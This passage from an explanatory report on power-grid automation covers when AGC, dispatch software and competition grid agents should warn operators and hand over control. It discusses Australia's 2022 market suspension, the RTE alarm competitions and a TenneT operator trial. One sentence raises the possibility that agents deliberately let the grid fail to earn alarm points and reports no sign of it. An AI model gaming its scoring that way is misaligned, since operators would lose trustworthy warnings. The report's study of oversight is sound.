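Suppose that at 17:00 demand starts to rise above the forecast, with the gap growing by 10 MW a minute. AGC can raise the output of its plants by 300 MW, so it covers the gap until 17:30. Until then, the area control error stays near zero and frequency looks normal. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a failure in this way, by compensating for a trend until nobody can control it.

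The warning should therefore depend on how hard AGC is working. An alarm on the area control error would come at about 17:30, but one that sounds when AGC has used a third of its capacity would come at 17:10. A warning at 17:10 does not give the operator 20 minutes to decide, though. If the remedy is a gas turbine that takes ten minutes to start, the operator has to order it by 17:20:

time to decide = time until the limit − time for the remedy to work

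The message at 17:10 might be: "Demand is 100 MW above forecast and the gap is growing by 10 MW a minute. AGC has used 100 of its 300 MW to cover it and will run out at 17:30. Start turbine 2 by 17:20. If nobody answers, it will start automatically." An operator told only that demand was high might see that frequency was normal and conclude that nothing was wrong, or might order another 100 MW to cover a gap that AGC was already covering. People tend to follow instructions even when the instructions are wrong, so the message should appear beside the demand reading it is based on and, if possible, a second reading from separate meters.

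The operator's reply should be a decision, such as starting the turbine, refusing to start it or taking over from AGC. Pressing a button that only silences the alarm shows that someone heard it, but not that they understood it. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the software should contact a second person, such as the shift supervisor. In Ohio in 2003, nobody checked that the warnings sent to IT staff had reached the control room. Engineers also have to limit the number of these messages, since an operator can deal with only so many in a shift.

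The software needs a default, set beforehand, for when no operator answers. Starting the turbine is a sensible default if the rules let software commit a plant without approval, because the operator can reverse it and lose only some fuel. Switching AGC off would be a bad default because nobody would be ready to take over from it. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

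Every task also needs a visible record of whether the operator or the software is in charge. Suppose the operator orders 100 MW more from a plant while AGC is still raising output to cover the same gap. The grid then has 100 MW too much, and AGC starts to undo the operator's order. If the operator leaves the gap to AGC while AGC is set to leave it to the operator, neither closes it. The display could show "turbine 2: operator, since 17:14" beside the turbine's output, and the software should save each change of control automatically.

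The conditions for returning control to the software should be stricter than those for taking it away. Suppose the software checks its forecast error every hour, hands control to the operator when the error is above a limit, and takes it back as soon as the error is below that limit. If half the checks fail at random while a break is fading, control switches about 12 times a day. If the software instead needs 24 good checks in a row to take control back, it will almost never do so during that time. Once only 2% of checks fail, the average wait for 24 good checks in a row is about 31 hours.

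Real forecast errors persist from hour to hour, so 24 good checks are weaker evidence than they seem. Good forecasts on a mild day also don't show that a model has become reliable in severe cold. The operator should confirm that the original cause has gone before returning control. The software then has to start from the current state of the grid, because if it resumed its plan from 17:10, it might shut down the turbine the operator had just started.

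### Australia's market suspension, June 2022

In June 2022, staff at AEMO, Australia's system operator, took over decisions that its dispatch software normally makes, and returned them to the software about a week later. This account relies mainly on AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), which is detailed, but in it AEMO is judging its own performance.

The National Electricity Market has five regions in eastern and southern Australia. Every five minutes, its dispatch engine computes the cheapest set of offers that meets demand without overloading the network and sets a price in each region. To protect buyers, a rule caps a region's price at 300 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour once the past week's five-minute prices add up to more than $1,359,100. Cold weather, broken plants, coal shortages and expensive gas pushed Queensland's prices past that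 threshold on 12 June. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next day.

The cap made the shortage worse. Gas in eastern Australia had been trading at $30 to $50 per gigajoule. At $40 per gigajoule, a plant that burns 10 gigajoules for each megawatt-hour would spend $400 on gas, but the cap let it earn only $300. Owners offered much less capacity, and AEMO had to order plants to make it available. The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022), an industry association's reading of these events, says the cap was "conceived for different circumstances". Like the automatic load shedding in Spain, the cap was a safeguard operating in a kind of emergency it was not meant for.

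AEMO's load forecasts remained accurate. From 10 to 24 June, the day-ahead forecast of the daily peak was off by an average of about 1.3%. A detector that monitored only load residuals would probably have missed the break, which was in how plant owners responded to prices.

Staff entered the orders to plants into the dispatch engine as constraints, which are limits the engine has to respect, and the constraints began to conflict. For example, there is no solution if an order requires a plant to produce 400 MW but local demand is 50 MW and the only line out of the area can carry 300 MW. When the engine can't resolve a conflict automatically, staff have to do it by hand. This normally happens in one or two five-minute intervals a year, but in June 2022 it happened in around 200 intervals over three days, nearly a quarter of all intervals in that period.

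The pricing rules also kept the cap from ending. AEMO had to calculate what prices would have been if it had not intervened, and count those prices towards the weekly total. Because there were so few offers, the calculated price in New South Wales was at its maximum of $15,100 in 56% of intervals between the first cap and the suspension. About seven and a half hours at that price exceeds the weekly threshold, so the cap would have stayed in place for as long as AEMO had to intervene on that scale.

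| Date in June 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | AEMO first orders a plant to make capacity available |
| 12–13 | The price cap takes effect in all four mainland regions |
| 15 | AEMO suspends the market from the interval ending at 14:05 |
| 17 | AEMO sends 110 notices about its orders, the most in one day |
| 22 | AEMO publishes its conditions for ending the suspension |
| 23 | The dispatch engine sets prices again from 04:00 |
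| 24 | The suspension ends at 14:00 |

AEMO's staff had been taking over authority for days before the suspension. AEMO's procedures suggest suspending the market when manual instructions affect at least 20% of a region's expected demand. On 13 June, its orders affected about 3,500 MW in Queensland and New South Wales, or 23% of their usual combined June demand, and on 14 June about 31%. These orders show that staff were already making many of the engine's decisions while the market was officially running as normal. AEMO may not have missed its threshold, though, because not all of the orders needed manual dispatch instructions.

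### What people took over

AEMO's staff began planning generation about 24 hours ahead. They spoke every day with the owners of plants that were short of fuel. These calls gave staff information that AEMO's planning software lacked, because the fuel limits owners had submitted to it before the suspension appear to have been too optimistic. A day-ahead team tried to tell owners by early afternoon whether to expect an order for the next day. Some decisions required looking further ahead. AEMO once used extra coal from plants with limited stocks because the next day's wind forecast was low and much more wind was due the day after.

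Where possible, software still sent plants their instructions electronically, through the market systems or AGC, according to AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022). This saved staff from phoning every plant with each change, but it also made it less clear who was in charge. Staff at first controlled individual plants' output by entering limits, but the engine overrode these when the plants were needed to relieve an overloaded part of the network or a shortage of reserve.

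From about 16 June, staff mostly used another kind of constraint, designed for plants that fail to follow instructions. It sets a plant's target to its last measured output and makes the engine schedule the other plants around it. Staff found this solution only after the suspension had begun, and a better handover would have had such a control ready and tested beforehand.

AEMO's workload was heavy. In two weeks it sent 483 notices about its orders to plants, including cancellations. It sent 110 of them on 17 June, an average of one every 13 minutes. Planning staff supported the control room, and AEMO stopped issuing some of its less serious warnings about low reserves to concentrate on those that might require action.

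No customers lost power involuntarily. The AEMC (2023), which makes the market's rules, credited AEMO's "extraordinary efforts". This shows that skilled people can take over a national dispatch process when they have days to organise it. It is weaker evidence that they can do so within minutes, and AEMO had trouble with some handovers that had to happen that quickly.

Early on 13 June, before the suspension, Queensland ran short of reserve, which no forecast had predicted. AEMO's operators knew what to do and began ordering plants to raise their output at 06:00, but the plants took too long to respond, and many did not start raising output until about 06:55. Power flowing into Queensland exceeded the secure limit from about 06:30 to 07:30, by as much as 387 MW. Disconnecting customers would have taken about 15 minutes to have an effect, and AEMO decided against it because it expected the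 plants to close the gap.

On 17 June, demand rose by about 900 MW in 15 minutes, more than the forecast allowed for. AGC normally had at least 220 MW available to raise output, but for one interval it had as little as 58 MW. Frequency fell to 49.79 Hz, compared with Australia's normal 50 Hz, and took almost seven minutes to settle. AEMO found no sign that a plant or line had failed. A warning that AGC had little capacity left could have come before frequency dropped.

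### Returning control in stages

The suspension removed the pricing problem that had kept the cap in place. AEMO now set prices from a published schedule, and they could not exceed $300. A week contains about 2,000 five-minute intervals, so the weekly total was at most about $600,000 once the earlier extreme prices were more than seven days old. That was well below the threshold, and the cap ended in South Australia on 22 June and in the other regions on 23 June. The need for orders also fell as plants returned from repairs and information about fuel improved.

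AEMO ran the dispatch engine in parallel for 24 hours and checked that it could find workable solutions before giving pricing back to it. The engine's prices took effect at 04:00 on 23 June, while the market was still formally suspended. AEMO planned to watch the results for at least another 24 hours. It would end the suspension only if few intervals needed manual repair, the remaining orders were manageable, and the original problems were unlikely to return within 24 hours. The last condition is stricter than a check on current performance, because the engine might work well on a mild, windy day and fail again the next evening.

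AEMO restored all the regions together. Restoring them one at a time was possible, but AEMO considered it unlikely because its systems run the market as a whole and a partial suspension would affect the power lines between regions.

The staged return also exposed a software fault. On the morning of 23 June, AEMO's systems published prices of zero for the services that keep frequency steady, although the engine had calculated the correct prices. The fault appeared only when the market was suspended but prices came from the engine, a combination the staged return had created. The 24-hour parallel run had tested the engine, but the fault was in the program that copied the engine's results into the market database.

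AEMO worried that suppliers might withdraw those services if the zero prices continued. It told the market about the error at 07:11, had found the cause by 08:30, and used software to substitute the correct prices from the interval ending at 09:05. The suspension ended the next afternoon, after four hours' notice.

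## Can a grid agent warn its operator before it fails?

AEMO's staff had days to prepare to take over from the dispatch engine. An operator who takes over from a program that reroutes power in real time might have half an hour, and only if the program sends a warning before it fails. In 2021 RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, held a competition to see whether programs could give such warnings. The best entry gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts.

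This early result came from a simulated grid with a simulated operator. Later competitions changed what counts as a warning. Real operators have since tried AI assistants, but in the most detailed trial the software never gave them bad advice, so it could not show how they would respond to it.

### The rules of the 2021 competition

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the competition drew 100 participants. They entered agents, programs that observe the grid every five minutes and choose what to do. The grid had 36 substations, the points where lines meet, and each agent had to run it for 24 separate weeks. An agent could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or, at a higher cost, change the output of power plants. It could test an action in a simulator first, but it couldn't see future demand or failures.

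An opponent program disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. It did so at random times and selected from the same ten lines, favouring heavily loaded ones. The power then moved to other lines, and a line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected too. If any customers lost power, the run ended as a blackout.

At any step the agent could send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used 1 unit of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most 3 units and regained 1.5 a day. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

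An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout. Marot and colleagues considered a later alarm useless, because the operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier one too unselective. They set the ideal at 35 minutes and gave this formula for a valid alarm:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |minutes of warning − 35| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An agent scored 100 if it kept the grid running all week and −200 if the grid blacked out without a valid warning. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

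### Five warnings in eight blackouts

The two best agents, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The table shows the weeks in which at least one of them failed, with the best alarm each agent sent.

| Week | xd_silly: minutes of warning | Score | SupremaciaChina: minutes of warning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December A | 10 | −200 | 10 | −200 |
| December B | 45 | 56 | 40 | 64 |
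| February | 10 | −200 | 15 | 24 |
| January A | 20 | 42.7 | 75 | −200 |
| January B | 35 | 66.7 | 45 | 56 |
| June | 35 | 100 | Survived | – |
| March | Survived | – | 10 | −200 |
| November A | 40 | 64 | 10 | −200 |
| November B | 10 | −200 | 20 | 42.7 |

SupremaciaChina gave valid warnings before four of its eight blackouts, one fewer than xd_silly. Six of the seven failed warnings came too late, often because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent disconnected an important high-voltage line. The seventh came 75 minutes before the blackout and scored the same as no warning, although a real operator might have found it more useful than the 15-minute warning that earned 24 points.

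These scores don't match the published formula. A 45-minute warning that named the wrong area should earn 40 points, not 56. Squaring the fraction in the formula reproduces every score in the table, but only if eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong area. Random guesses would have named the right area about three times in nine. The agents often predicted blackouts correctly, but an operator who trusted their warnings would usually have looked in the wrong area.

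The agents also sent many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. At its average of 0.63 alarms a day, xd_silly sent roughly 83 over the whole test, or about 17 for each blackout it correctly warned of. SupremaciaChina sent about 26 for each. Random alarms at xd_silly's rate would have fallen in the 50-minute window before a given blackout only about 2% of the time, so its alarms were better than chance. Some of the alarms without a subsequent blackout may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then escaped.

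Marot and colleagues concluded that the scoring had given entrants enough reason to work on their alarms. The evidence is mixed, since the top five would have finished in the same order on operating cost alone. Marot and colleagues also found no sign that either agent had cheated by letting the grid fail on purpose to collect points for an earlier alarm.

### How the agents decided to send an alarm

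The winning agent based its alarm on its own search for a solution. It used a neural network to predict how each action would change the load on the lines, looked for sequences of up to four actions, and tested the most promising ones in the simulator. It sent an alarm only when it found no sequence that cleared the overload. But four actions cover only 20 minutes, and the search ignored uncertainty about what might happen in that time. This probably explains why the agent had trouble giving 35 minutes' warning.

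SupremaciaChina relied more on fixed rules, which checked for overloads and disconnected lines. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and allowed one when the estimate was above 70%. Adding the model improved the alarm score by a few points in the team's own tests. But the agent reacted quickly to any overload, and it had less than one alarm left in its budget 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for xd_silly.

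In one January week, for example, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, ran out of alarm budget, and made a long series of grid changes that didn't prevent the blackout. xd_silly got through the same point with four actions. It didn't fail until an hour and a half before the end of the week, and because it had saved some of its budget, it could send a valid alarm 20 minutes ahead.

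Running out of alarm budget sometimes helped the agents' timing. In two other weeks, both sent their last alarm at nearly the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think they would probably have sent more if they could. The organisers concluded that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough".

### A better controller is harder to warn about

In a follow-up test, Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rules to two agents: one that never took any action, and a capable one that used the simulator to search for corrective actions. Each agent attempted 24 month-long scenarios and completed none, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

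The simple rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The improved rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack next, and sent an alarm if a loss would cause a large overload.

| Failures with a valid warning, out of 24 | Agent that did nothing | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14 | 10 |
| Improved rule | 21 | 13 |

An alarm rule based on overloads works well when nobody corrects them, because a blackout nearly always follows. The capable agent cleared many of its overloads, so the rule raised needless alarms that used up the alarm budget before the real failure. The agent's remaining failures also had more complicated causes, because it had already dealt with the simple problems. Some came so soon after an attack that no alarm based on the current state of the grid could have arrived in time.

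A better controller can therefore make warnings less reliable even as it makes blackouts rarer. With the improved rule, 3 of the do-nothing agent's 24 failures came without a valid warning, compared with 11 of the capable agent's 24. At those rates, the capable agent would have to fail about a quarter as often as the do-nothing agent for the operator to face fewer blackouts without a valid warning. With fewer failures, the operator would also get less practice at taking over.

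The test involved only two agents, and the improvement from 10 warnings to 13 could be luck. Unlike xd_silly's alarm, the rules also did not account for what the capable agent could fix. But the result is a good reason to retest the alarms whenever engineers improve the controller, since a rule that worked for the old version may miss the new one's failures.

### The operator was a counter

When an agent sent an alarm, no person took over. The alarm reduced a number and the simulation continued, so even a perfect warning could not prevent a blackout. The competition therefore measured whether the warnings came at the right time, but not whether a person could have used them.

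A real operator's attention doesn't recover at a steady rate of 1.5 alarms a day, and a storm can use it up within minutes. The competition counted the twentieth alarm as much as the first, but needless alarms make people less willing to respond to the next one. Marot and colleagues chose the 35-minute ideal themselves and expected later competitions might adjust it.

The agents also had complete and correct measurements, and the opponent never disconnected more than one line at once. Warning of trouble on ten familiar lines is easier than warning of a regime break, when the simulator the agent uses to check its actions may be wrong. Researchers still use the 2021 grid, and Malik used it as the larger of the two grids in the 2026 tests of runtime shields.

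### From alarms to alerts

The 2022 competition focused on a grid with much more wind and solar power. The winning agent is described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022). It also ran in a demonstration assistant that suggested actions in under a second and showed their likely effects, while the operator made the final decision.

Warnings returned in 2023 in a different form. The agent now had to send an alert about a particular line before the opponent attacked it. The alert meant that the agent might not be able to prevent a blackout if that line failed. The agent no longer had to predict when the failure would happen, which had been nearly impossible when a sudden attack caused it. Operators already use contingency analysis to consider what would happen if a particular line failed.

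Grid2Op's documentation gives the default points for each attack:

| | Alert sent before the attack | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout within an hour | +2 | −10 |
| No blackout within an hour | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that losing the line leads to a blackout. An alert then earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, and silence earns −10p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/7, so an agent should send an alert when it estimates that p is above about 14%. This is the deferral rule from earlier, with points in place of dollars. The scoring doesn't penalize an alert about a line that the opponent doesn't attack, but in a control room that alert would still take up someone's attention.

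RTE and the Paris region organised the 2023 competition on a grid of 118 substations. The consultancy Artelys won, and its own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), gives the final scores.

| | Operating score | Renewable energy score | Alert score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
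| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

The totals fit weights of 60%, 15% and 25%. This time, the second-placed agent would have won by about 69 to 66 without the alert score. The alert scores can't be compared with the 2021 alarm scores, because the rules were so different.

Artelys also tested its agent in a more realistic simulator than the one it had trained on, which is closer to a regime break. The agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. The score left out alerts, so we can't tell whether the agent sent more of them when it became slightly worse at running the grid. This is what an operator would most need to know after a break.

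### Learning to predict failure

Marot and colleagues had suggested that a learned alarm might do better than rules. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) tested this idea on about 40,000 failures of three agents. Its models used the current state of the grid to predict whether the agent would survive or would fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. They were 87% accurate at telling whether a failure was imminent.

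That may not be accurate enough for a control room. A program that checks the grid every five minutes makes 288 predictions a day. If 13% of them were false alarms on an ordinary day, the operator would get about 37, far more than the 1.5 a day that the 2021 budget could sustain. The real rate could be much lower, since the models learned from runs that ended in failure and may do better on calm days. The earliest prediction also gives only 25 minutes of warning, while RTE's competition treated 35 as ideal.

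Warnings are missing from a newer benchmark for grid agents, described by Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*. They designed it with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, and it has 39 tasks on grids of up to 118 substations. Agents must keep the grid running for a month. The reward in each step is

reward = α × survival + β × spare line capacity − η × cost

where α, β and η are weights. An agent that fails without warning gets the same reward as one that sends an alarm half an hour earlier. The benchmark does reward agents for avoiding trouble in the first place, and standard learning methods still have much room to improve at that. But the follow-up test from 2021 suggests that better control won't bring better warnings with it.

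### European assistants for operators

The main successor to the 2021 work on warnings is AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. The project's framework paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), cites the 2021 alarms as a way to keep operators in the loop and calls for continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour.

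The project has combined its software in an open-source platform called AINETUS. The platform includes agents, models that predict when an agent will fail, and a screen where operators can see warnings and adopt suggestions. According to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, the plan was to connect these parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software, has taken on the platform.

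One of the project's experiments shows why an agent's warnings need to be tested with bad data. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) disturbed an agent's readings of a small simulated grid. Under random disturbances, the agent still survived for about 95% of its usual time. When another program learned to choose the most damaging disturbances, all three measures of the agent's performance fell below 30%. An alarm that relies on the same readings could easily fail too.

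By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. These procedures are clearly better than a counter, but they are a method for running trials with people and not yet a result.

### Eight operators at TenneT

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has run the most detailed trial with real operators. Its GridOptions tool checks the next day's forecast for overloaded lines and suggests ways to reroute the power. It shows several options with the evidence for and against each, so the operator has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Operators make every decision and carry out every action. At the start of 2025 the tool covered only eight substations, and simple switching could reduce the load on congested lines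 by 10% to 20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the trial, one at a time, in the control room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average score | Operators |
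|---|---|---|
| Success at 11 small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and nobody failed a task. But a workload of zero suggests the tasks were easy, and two of the three people who rated the workload were included because they had done especially well in the first part. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give different results.

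They also acknowledge that the tool never gave a poor solution during the trial. The trial therefore shows that operators could use good advice, but not whether they would notice bad advice. TenneT's operators have far more expertise than the students in Skitka's experiment, who often missed their aid's mistakes, but whether they would do better still needs testing. The operators sometimes skipped the last step, looking at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This ordinarily saves time, but they could miss a mistake when conditions are unusual.

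### Tools in use in 2026

Tools that suggest how to reroute power are spreading. NESO found them partly developed and operational at 13 system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considered the technology immature.

Other new assistants are less involved in controlling the grid. In April 2026, Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, presented one that helps control-room staff with analysis but doesn't intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026). *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes using language models to run grid studies and help train new operators. If such a tool fails, the operator loses some help but is still in charge of the grid.

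Switzerland's grid operator has gone further, with an AI tool that decides how much control energy the grid needs and automatically activates the cheapest offers (Swissgrid, 2026). Control energy is power that plants add or withdraw to correct imbalances. Operators regularly check the results, but unless the tool also warns them in advance, they may learn of a bad decision only after it has taken effect.

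## How can deference be tested before a break comes?

Engineers usually judge a load forecast by its average error over a year, which shows very little about how the forecast performs during a regime break because breaks take up so few days. Before the lockdown, EDF's ordinary model had an error of 1.39%. If a storm raised that to 10% for three days, the annual average would rise only to 1.46%. A rival model with an error of 1.29% on ordinary days and 10% in the storm would average 1.36%. It would rank above a model that stayed at 1.39% all year, even during the storm, although the steadier model would be much safer for a control room.

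Average error hides the same weakness in models that learn to approximate the calculation of a secure, low-cost dispatch. *LUMINA* (2026) found that error rose with demand for every model design, and that some designs did far worse than others at the highest loads. It recommends sending such cases to a conventional solver.

Forecast accuracy doesn't measure whether the system raises an alarm in time or whether the operator can then take over. Engineers can test both by replaying past breaks, simulating new ones, running the system in the background on live data, and giving operators unannounced breaks in a training simulator.

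### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How a useless system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the break to the alarm | Raise an alarm every day |
| False handovers a year | Handovers when nothing had broken | Never raise an alarm |
| Cost during the transfer | Extra fuel, reserve and unserved demand until the operator is in control, compared with the same run without a handover | Hand over only on quiet days |
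| Operator recovery time | Time from the handover message until the grid is within its limits and the operator has a workable plan | Hand over only easy problems |
| Correct returns | Share of returns to automation that last at least a week | Return control months late |

A system should therefore have to meet all the pass marks at once, and testers should run a few useless systems alongside it for comparison, because a useless system can match a real one on a single measure. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested forecasting models on daily rainfall data in which about 73% of the days were dry. One model scored 0.6398 on a standard measure of error, exactly what a forecast of no rain would have scored. Similarly, in a year with one three-day storm, a detector that never raises an alarm would be right on 362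 days, an accuracy of 99.2%.

Average error also gives the same weight to an error at three in the morning as to one at the evening peak. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) call for measures of when errors happen, how long the forecast takes to recover and how long it stays beyond an operating limit (*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*).

### Keeping hindsight out of a replay

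In a replay, the system runs through a past break one day at a time, using only the information available on each day. It is easy to include later information by mistake. EDF's researchers, for instance, used observed temperatures, which no forecaster has the day before. The 2021 competition to forecast demand after COVID-19 supplied actual weather forecasts, whose temperatures were off by an average of 3.0°C during 2020. De Vilmarest and Goude reduced that error to 1.7°C with a statistical correction.

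The method can also benefit from hindsight. De Vilmarest and Goude improved their VIKING algorithm after the competition and published results only for the final version. That is reasonable when presenting an algorithm, but to find out how a system would have performed, a tester has to freeze the code and every setting before the replay starts.

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay that gave entrants little chance to look up the outcomes. The competition ran from 15 March to 13 April 2021 on data from two months earlier, released a day at a time. The organizers didn't reveal the city, and they banned outside data. Of the 37 teams that started, 20 finished, and only nine clearly beat a benchmark that copied demand from the latest day of the same type. But the ban on outside data also excluded the news, which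 is often the operator's main advantage over the software. A replay that tests deference should include news reports, each released when the replay reaches the time it was published.

It is harder to keep a past break out of a pretrained model's training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the published work on 22 such models and found that only 6% were never used to train any of them. Excluding the test data from training isn't enough either, because a model can learn the 2020 stock market crash from German share prices and reproduce it for American ones. In the same way, a model could learn the effect of a lockdown from Italian electricity demand and reproduce it for France.

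How much this helps a model is uncertain. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts by Chronos, a family of pretrained models, for rain gauges in its training data and nearby gauges outside it. Training on a gauge probably reduced the models' error by less than about 5%, if at all, on the measure used to train them. But Chronos had probably trained on each day of those records only about once. When the researchers added copies of a record to the training data of six models, five began to forecast it noticeably better after 8 to 80 repetitions. Because the nearby gauges had recorded the same storms, the gauge comparison can't show how much a model gains from training on related series, which is the bigger worry with a lockdown. The safest choice for a replay is a model whose training data end before the break.

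### The French lockdown, from cut-off to pass mark

Suppose a tester wants to know whether EDF's forecast, combined with the cumulative-sum alarm described earlier, would have prompted operators for help in time. The tester fits the model to data up to the end of August 2019, fixes the alarm's settings at k = 0.5 and h = 5, and counts false alarms over the 197 days from 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020. From 16 March, the tester feeds the system each day's demand as it became available, along with the weather forecasts issued at the time. Nobody enters a break date unless the system prompts for one.

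The tester also writes down the pass marks beforehand. One of them is a limit of one false alarm in the 197 days. In theory, false alarms occur about once every 470 days, or an average of 0.4 times in this period, but persistent errors would make them more frequent.

The other pass mark is for the forecast error in the first month. It was 1.39% before the lockdown and 4.83% after it if nobody adjusted the model, an increase of 3.44 percentage points. Requiring the system to remove half of that increase gives a pass mark of

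1.39 + 3.44 ÷ 2 = 3.11%

This limits how late the alarm can be. With the break date entered, EDF's dynamic filter had an error of 2.73% over the 31 days. Suppose the forecast is as poor as the unadjusted model's until someone enters the date, and as good as the filter's afterwards. Each poor day then adds (4.83 − 2.73) ÷ 31, or about 0.07 points, to the 31-day error, so there can be at most five poor days.

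| Date in March 2020 | What happens in the replay |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 | Demand falls, and the alarm's running sum reaches about 2.3 |
| Tuesday 17 | The sum reaches about 4.7 |
| Wednesday 18 | The sum reaches about 7.0, above the threshold of 5 |
| Thursday 19 | With Wednesday's data complete, the system asks the operator what has changed, and the operator enters the date of the lockdown |
| Friday 20 | The first day whose forecast can use the answer |

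Four bad days give an error of about 3.0%, which narrowly passes. If the demand data arrived two days late, the system would fail. It seems fair to assume that the error stays steady before the response, since Obst and colleagues report a root mean square error for the unadjusted model of 3,005 MW on the first two days and 2,961 MW for the month.

Passing the test also depends on the operator's answer. Every method in the French comparison that ran without knowing about the lockdown would fail, even the best, which had an error of 3.66%. But the replay makes the operator's answer too easy, because anyone who takes the test today knows what happened in March 2020.

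The tester should keep the replay running long enough to check when the system returns to its ordinary model. From mid-April to early June, that model's error was still 3.12%, compared with 1.62% for the filter with the break date. A system that switched back in mid-April because demand had steadied would have done so too early.

### How little a few breaks can prove

Suppose a system catches every break in a set of replays. If its true miss rate is p and the breaks are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still give such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

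p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Breaks replayed, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if the system caught the break in all five replays, it could still miss nearly half of all breaks. If it missed one of the five, its miss rate could be as high as 66%. At New England's rate of 11 alarms in nine years, collecting 59 breaks would take about 48 years, and by then the grid and the software would have changed.

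Testing on more regions adds less evidence than it seems to. The lockdowns in France, Italy, Spain and New York had the same cause and came within weeks of each other, so they count for much less than four independent breaks. They also provide no evidence about frozen meters. Testers should name the breaks before they see any results, because the choice can affect which model looks best. Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis of forecasting benchmarks in which a favourable choice of four datasets could make 46% of the models look like the best.

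False handovers are much easier to measure because there are plenty of ordinary days. After one year without a false handover, the 95% upper bound on their rate is three a year. After five such years, it is 0.6 a year.

### Synthetic breaks and injected faults

Engineers can make as many breaks as they need by altering real data or the settings of a grid simulator.

| Kind of break | How to simulate it | How to make it harder |
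|---|---|---|
| Demand behaviour changes | Lower weekday demand in a past spring by 10% | Delay the morning peak as well |
| Inputs leave the past range | Lower a past winter's temperatures by 10°C and calculate demand from a model of home heating | Make the temperature fall within hours, on a holiday weekend |
| A measurement fails | Repeat a meter's last reading for 12 hours | Make the reading drift slowly instead |
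| The grid responds differently | Run a simulator with fewer spinning generators | Remove a large plant at the same time |

Zhao and colleagues want every such test to record the original data, the rule that altered them, the settings and a level of difficulty. Testers can then find the point at which a system starts to fail, and combine settings to simulate, for example, a cold spell and a broken meter at the same time. They also require difficulty to rise predictably with the settings. Engineers have to check that it does, because larger shifts did not always reduce accuracy more in the traffic forecasts of Bishi and colleagues. A safer measure of a synthetic break's difficulty is the error, in megawatts, of an unadjusted forecast.

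Tests should pair each real change with a data fault that produces the same reading. Suppose a demand reading falls from 10,000 to 9,000 MW. In one test demand has really fallen, and in the other the meter is wrong. Software that has only this reading will respond the same way in both tests. If it relearns from the reading, it passes the first test, but in the second its forecast becomes 1,000 MW too low. To pass both, it has to compare the reading with another source, such as plant output plus imports, or ask the operator.

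Testers also need to inject faults into the tools. They could stall the alarm program while its server keeps running, as happened in Ohio in 2003, and measure how long it takes someone in the control room to notice. An automatic check that only confirms the server is running would miss this fault.

### Breaks that nobody imagined

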